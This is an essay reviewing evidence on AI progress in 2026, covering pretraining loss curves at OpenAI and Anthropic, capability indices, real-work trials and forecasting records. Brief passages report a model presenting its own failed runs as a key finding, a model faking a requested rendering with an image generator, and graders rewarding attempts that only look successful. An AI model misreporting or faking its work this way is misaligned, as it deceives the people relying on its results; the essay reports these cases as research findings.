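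Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, as when reinforcement learning started to work well. Outsiders can do little to decide between these explanations. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw much more than they could publish.

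The estimated pace is easier to challenge, because one strong model family could account for much of it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Mythos scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on AECI, a gain that would have taken around six months at the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may belong to a new tier of larger models, in which case the jump could be temporary. Anthropic's own trend estimates at the time depended heavily on where the bend was placed. Growth rose 1.86-fold with a bend at Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with one at Opus 4.6. Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend in Epoch AI's version of the index.

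Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because adding the latest ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This is some evidence that the underlying rate has risen, since after a one-off jump the estimated rate should fall as later models return to the old one. But the later models may share whatever made Mythos strong, and all of these scores come from Anthropic's own index. If the jump was temporary, the next few generations of models should fall back towards the old rate.

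## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss gives a partial check on the capability indices, because it doesn't depend on benchmarks or reinforcement learning. Outsiders had very little of this data until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record. It covers 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI scored them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. Pachocki accepted that publishing would help competitors, but he wanted developers to start using loss in shared safety standards.

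overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the one for GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability given to the true next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
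| The first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token stretch of code about three million times more probable.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, it fell by 0.117 over the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. That put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

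The factor of seven is uncertain because few models have come out since the bend. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The old rate also averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Loss in the main line of models fell quickly, stayed nearly flat for a long time, and then fell quickly again.

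### What steady scaling would have looked like

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute removes the same percentage of the reducible loss every year, so the yearly falls get smaller.

Suppose OpenAI had increased its pretraining compute fivefold every year after GPT-4, about the usual pace for frontier language models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor or the exponent for the loss on its code, so this example uses Chinchilla's exponent of 0.178 and assumes a floor of 0.5.

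| Years after GPT-4 | Loss | Fall during the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Under steady scaling with an unchanged method, each year's fall in loss is three-quarters of the previous year's, whatever the loss floor. The falls should therefore shrink, so a sevenfold speed-up must have some other cause.

But the example also makes the plateau look more unusual than the bend. On these assumptions, steady scaling would have brought the loss down to about 0.64 by November 2026, well below OpenAI's 0.76, even after the fastest fall in its record. A higher floor or a smaller exponent would shrink the gap.

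GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and had a clearly lower loss, which is evidence that scaling hadn't stopped working in the meantime. GPT-5.5, which came out after the bend, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 drop only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level OpenAI had reached a year earlier. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued. That seems right about pretraining as a method, although the loss of OpenAI's main models did plateau.

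### The same loss, 22 points apart

Reasoning models arrived between 2023 and late 2025, and Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures improved faster around that time. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved over the same years, so judging the company by loss alone would have missed almost all of its progress.

Comparing some pairs of models separates the two kinds of progress quite cleanly. Faisal reports the scores below, which are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

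| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their pretraining loss is practically the same. Models without reasoning training gained about six points a year on a different scale, Epoch AI's index. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, those models would have needed nearly four years to gain 22 points. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

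Anthropic's models give a smaller example. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

A reasoning model can detect a mistake in its working and go back, but that doesn't improve the base model's score on a fixed stretch of code.

These results don't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, because that study compared models trained on the same data, before any reinforcement learning. Lower loss still seems to help models without reasoning training, as GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4.5 was also newer, so some of the gain may have come from better post-training.

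### Why the capability indices did not bend in 2026

Neither Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) nor METR's own (MCI) has a break at the time of the bend in OpenAI's loss trend, although one should have appeared if lower loss makes models more capable. Going by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.117 in loss would correspond to a rise of about 40 ECI points in nine months, while the index normally rises by 14 points in a year.

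METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that a model's ability depends on both its loss and how well it uses additional output tokens (the text it writes while working towards an answer). Both indices let models write at length, so a model can score better through lower loss or better use of those tokens. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

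In an invented example, an index rises by 14 points a year. In the first year, 12 of those points come from better use of output tokens and two from lower loss. In the second, five come from better use of output tokens and nine from lower loss. The index rises in a straight line even though the loss curve bends sharply.

The explanation fits the plateau years well, but it fits 2026 only if gains from the use of output tokens happened to slow just as loss began to fall faster. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from improving the use of output tokens to pretraining, but the published data don't show whether it did. Researchers could test the explanation by making old and new models answer immediately, without writing out any working. If METR's researchers are right, scores on that test should start to rise faster in 2026, as loss started to fall faster.

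The indices could also be missing a real acceleration. They have few data points in any given year, and their units are arbitrary. METR regards its note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

### Three explanations of the bend

The most consequential possibility is that AI now does enough of the research to speed up pretraining. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this credible. Davidson notes that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more compute.

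The timing fits badly, at least for the start of the bend. The largest pretraining runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so a model released in March 2026 was probably in training by the end of 2025, with its design settled earlier. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that better methods take three to six months longer to show up through pretraining than through post-training. On these estimates, AI would have had to be speeding up the research considerably by mid-2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed even to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it has already happened.

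A more ordinary explanation comes from a contributor to the forum LessWrong. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Several things would have followed at once:

1. OpenAI applied two years of human research to a single new model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in roughly these terms.
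2. It had far more computing power available than its earlier pretraining runs had used.
3. It scaled up several times in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, enough for further runs if they overlapped.

gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It accounts for the plateau as well as the bend, and it fits the scaling example above, in which OpenAI is still catching up. AI-assisted research explains only the bend. The two can also both be true, with stored-up work starting the fall and AI help prolonging it.

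If the loss fell mainly because OpenAI drew on a store of research and unused compute, the fall should slow once that store runs out. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper as the assistants improve. A chart of loss against training compute instead of date, which Raschka would like to see, would help separate these explanations sooner. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI mostly used more compute. If they lie well below it, better methods account for much of the fall, and the next question would be when people or AI systems came up with those methods.

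The last explanation is that the bend comes from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape is an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data are limited.

A small test set makes each loss less certain. But all the models were scored on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all, and luck is unlikely to produce a sustained fall over several models. The test set's narrowness is a bigger concern than its size. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than the models improved in general. Scoring the same 13 models on ordinary prose would show whether this happened.

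Another possible explanation is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, as OpenAI confirms in the documentation for its open-weight models. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for that, newer models look worse than they are. If, for example, the new tokens contained 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old tokens, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

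This change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026. It could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the old rate was faster than it looks and the speed-up was less than sevenfold. Reporting loss per character instead of per token would show whether this happened.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve, running from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

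Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. For example, if two developers each cut their loss by 0.15 in a year, that is 7.5 times the earlier rate for one that had been cutting 0.02 a year, but only 1.5 times for one that had been cutting 0.10.

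This comparison supports gw's explanation for most of OpenAI's sevenfold figure, because Anthropic, which never stalled, shows a much weaker bend. It doesn't rule out a contribution from AI-assisted research. Anthropic had no obvious backlog in pretraining, so if its loss did start falling faster, something other than a backlog must have contributed.

More compute may not be the main reason for this progress. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. Outsiders had assumed much larger runs, so better methods must have contributed more, and compute less, than their estimates implied.

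Nostalgebraist, another LessWrong contributor, makes an argument similar to gw's about capability. In a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same change in training, made a year later, rather than from AI doing research. The scores are sparse and noisy, but this is a real alternative to METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration.

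### What loss can forecast

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss alone as a limit on AI development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his three reasons: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the loss by changing how they train or test, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

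In Kaplan's view, loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A forecaster who knows that the next base model will have a lower loss can reasonably expect it to be at least as good as today's with similar post-training, but can't infer from the loss how much reinforcement learning will improve it.

Even the lower bound concerns general strength, not particular abilities, so Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss still holds. Outsiders could hardly have predicted this, because the scale is based on OpenAI's private code. OpenAI had better data and did forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems from smaller models, but it was forecasting a score on a test it already had. There is no known public forecast that a loss of 0.76 would bring breakthroughs in mathematics. Such a forecast would also have to specify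 the reinforcement learning, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss and very different abilities.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not specify which. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the rate since February 2026, or in about three years at the old rate. Neither trend shows what the model would be able to do at that loss.

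## Differences between tasks

Lower pretraining loss should help a model with most tasks that involve text. Reinforcement learning helps with a narrower range of tasks, because the developer must be able to score every attempt quickly and accurately.

The speed of feedback matters because a model learns from very many attempts. A computer can test a short program in seconds, but Newsroom America points out that success is slow to confirm in work such as choosing a new research direction. If it takes a year to find out whether a direction was good, the developer gets one round of feedback a year.

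A grader's accuracy matters most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts. A perfect grader would reward only that attempt, but a grader who misjudges one attempt in 20 would reward about six, five of them failures that look like successes. Training on those rewards would mostly teach the model to fool the grader. If the model succeeds half the time, 95% of the same grader's rewards go to successful attempts, so a mediocre grader does much less harm on tasks the model can already do.

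If this explanation is right, models should be better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, and their performance on verifiable tasks should have improved faster since reasoning models arrived. These are separate predictions, because models could be much worse at open-ended tasks but improving faster at them.

The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits the second prediction. But as Epoch AI notes, developers have targeted these fields, and that effort alone could explain some of the speed-up. Checkable answers also don't guarantee a speed-up, because a computer can check the answers in WeirdML V2 and progress there did not accelerate.

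### Mathematics and games

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. A second version of the benchmark came out in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems, but the revision is very unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

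AI has also solved problems that had no known answer. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s (discussed in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). OpenAI also showed that a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations in the standard linear-circuit model, fewer than the *n* log *n* of the usual method.

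The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Fourier result come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such a checker can supply accurate rewards during training and can later pick out the one good proof in a thousand attempts. Proposals for a research programme can't be checked this way, so somebody has to read all thousand of them.

The progress in mathematics probably came from pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, because the OpenAI base model that first produced groundbreaking mathematics also had a much lower pretraining loss than earlier base models.

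Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won only 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The models contain a lot of information about this game, which is nearly ten years old, but they also did reasonably well at a sequel released in 2026.

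Models perform unevenly even among verifiable fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI and 164 on a software version. If a point represents about the same amount of progress on both, the difference is around five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

### Designing evaluations and doing Epoch's work

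METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Over the same period, the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's time-horizon suite, which is mostly technical, kept doubling every few months.

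These results support the prediction that models are worse at open-ended work, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast models improve. If designs had gone from hopeless to nearly useful in a year, METR's researchers would still have counted none as useful. All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress on other tasks in the same way.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. It began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to hand over his job in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The models he used failed every task. In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a larger trial, which worked like this:

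1. It chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design.
2. It gave each of six models roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account.
3. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.
4. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, using a list of requirements for each task.

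The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

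The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow and still produced a cluttered chart.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using models as graders in training.

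GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have similar ECI scores. The index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in this kind of work. Anthropic's best score had risen 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's hadn't changed. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic was improving very quickly at tasks that no program can grade well.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. This keeps the trial useful, but it means the remaining tasks will always be ones that models can't yet do.

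Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He writes that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps have become harder to describe because they no longer come mainly from simple errors.

### The Remote Labor Index

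The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is a more demanding test of the prediction because scores on it started so low. It uses 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to audio and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good.

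| Best result | Projects done at a professional standard |
| --- | --- |
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The best result rose very fast and fairly steadily. Its odds (successes divided by failures) grew by about 30% a month in both the first seven months and the next five. The score gained 13 points in the first period and 25 in the second, which looks like acceleration, but points understate improvement when scores are near zero.

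Some of the improvement came from better conditions for the models. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $150. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These changes reflect how people would use the models in practice, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

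The same tests show why such work is hard to reward. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators, at about 3%. The Center then tried the judge on two newer models. For one of them, GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects and people passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge accepted wasn't good enough.

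In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. It faked the picture with an image generator, while the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and today's AI models are still poor at using 3D software. A developer who used an AI judge with this weakness to assign rewards would risk training AI models to produce convincing fakes.

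The index clearly counts against the claim that AI improves only where a program can check the result. It is weaker evidence against the claim that verifiable work improves *faster*, because 41% is still far below 98% and many freelance projects have parts that a program can check, such as whether a web app runs or a floor plan has the right dimensions. Training on those parts, and on using a computer in general, could raise scores even if nobody can automatically reward a tasteful ring design.

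### Is the gap widening?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects occur. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' weak results.

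Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and gives several examples:

- On a test of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' scores have moved steadily closer to those of experts. At the trend since 2023, they would match experts in the first half of 2028.
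- On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.
- On a test of "research taste", models design experiments to improve an AI system, and better designs need less compute. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.

Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer. He also argues that models apply some of what they learn on checkable tasks to tasks that are harder to check.

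Todd's examples are biased toward verifiable tasks. Someone has to score a task to show that models are improving at it, and a task is verifiable to the extent that it can be scored quickly and consistently. The test of research taste measures compute, which a program can count, so a developer could train a model on it directly. METR's evaluation-design task is a better test of Todd's view because it depends on the opinion of busy experts, and models have not yet produced anything useful on it.

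A widening gap and a constant lag are compatible, however. Suppose models go through the same improvement on two tasks, but two years later on the open-ended one:

| Year | Verifiable task | Open-ended task | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 4 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 5 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 |

Someone comparing the scores in years 2 to 4 would see the gap widen, although the second task is never more than two years behind. Kapoor and his co-authors would need to show that the lag in years is growing, and Todd would need to show that it isn't. Most tests of open-ended work are too new to settle this.

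### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks that AI completes in their own employees' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based horizon for the same models is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By his numbers, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with more than six hours when estimated from benchmarks.

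Naam also compares both companies with the best model available on 1 September 2026, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. This gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, but they partly reflect differences between models. He attributes the discrepancy to the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours clear-cut work that a computer can mark as a success or a failure.

Part of the discrepancy could come from whose work was timed, since METR's contractors were much slower than people who already knew the project. If OpenAI and Google timed their own staff, the same tasks would look much shorter than in METR's suite.

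An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an unclear request. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum. With the curve used earlier for METR's results (β = 0.6), the 80% horizon becomes five times shorter if such tasks make up 15% of the total. At 19% it becomes 32 times shorter, a factor nearly as large as Naam's ratio for OpenAI. At 20% the model has no 80% horizon, however well it does on the other tasks.

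These objections concern what the figures measure. Benchmarks can overstate a model's usefulness even if they measure its ability correctly. If a model fails at a request because it lacks a password, for example, the employee who made the request still has to do the work.

Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. This trend is harder to dismiss because neither the choice of people to time nor a fixed share of impossible tasks would change the growth rate. But four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve.

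A single task length may also be a poor summary of what models can do across mixed work. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### Driverless cars

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use driverless cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

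Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Americans drive about that far every 45 minutes, so the service is still tiny compared with ordinary driving.

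Self-driving cars could handle basic driving early on. By 2010, Google's test cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. To drive without that person, the cars had to handle situations that almost never happen. At half a million rides a week, a mistake that occurs once in a million rides happens about every two weeks.

Driving is also slow to verify because failures are rare, even though everyone can recognise a crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of fatal accidents was no higher than that of human drivers. That is close to Waymo's total after more than 15 years of development. Developers can simulate rare events, but only the kinds they think to include.

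In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no crashes or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its city service. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

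Regulation and reliability are hard to separate here, because the ban followed a real failure. But a regulator can stop a whole fleet over one kind of mistake even if the fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cost adds further delay. Copying software to another city costs almost nothing, but the company also needs cars, depots, charging and staff there.

The long wait for driverless cars is therefore poor evidence that learned systems gain abilities slowly. The early cars also relied heavily on hand-written rules for deciding what to do, so training doesn't explain all of their delays. Their history is a better guide to work in which a single mistake can kill someone and nobody has time to correct it. A coding assistant that fails one time in five can still sell, because a programmer can run faulty code, see it fail and ask the model to try again.

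## The record of forecasts

Brin and Musk expected driverless cars too soon, and the founders of AI made the same mistake about human-level AI. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967, Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quote.

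Open Philanthropy (2016) offers two explanations for the early optimism. Researchers believed that a few great principles explained all intelligent behaviour, and that studying chess was as good a way as any to find them. Some also expected to learn fairly soon how the human mind works. Neither mistake had much to do with parameter search, since most of these researchers wrote their programs by hand.

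Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. Experts made 62 of the 95, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them had to be wrong.

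The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a bad sign for the rest. This comparison is weaker, because a prediction made in 2005 for 2025 could not have failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

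They blame the poor record mostly on a lack of feedback. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so forecasters could spend their whole careers without learning that they were wrong. Benchmarks changed this, because a forecast of next year's score proves right or wrong within a year.

### Benchmarks arrive early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. The best score on the maths benchmark MATH was then 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they predicted progress even that fast. On MMLU, they predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat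 slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

The forecasters' error was partly excusable, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed and the contest's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

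The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
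| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes in the table weren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than to four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

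The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The direction of the error also varied within AI. In a tournament on the Metaculus website, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as compute (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

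### A better year, with help from o3

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. The table comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a survey of 421 people. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
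| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

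(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they scale up the latest rate to a full year.)

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how far the scores moved. Some were too high and others too low, and forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who didn't.

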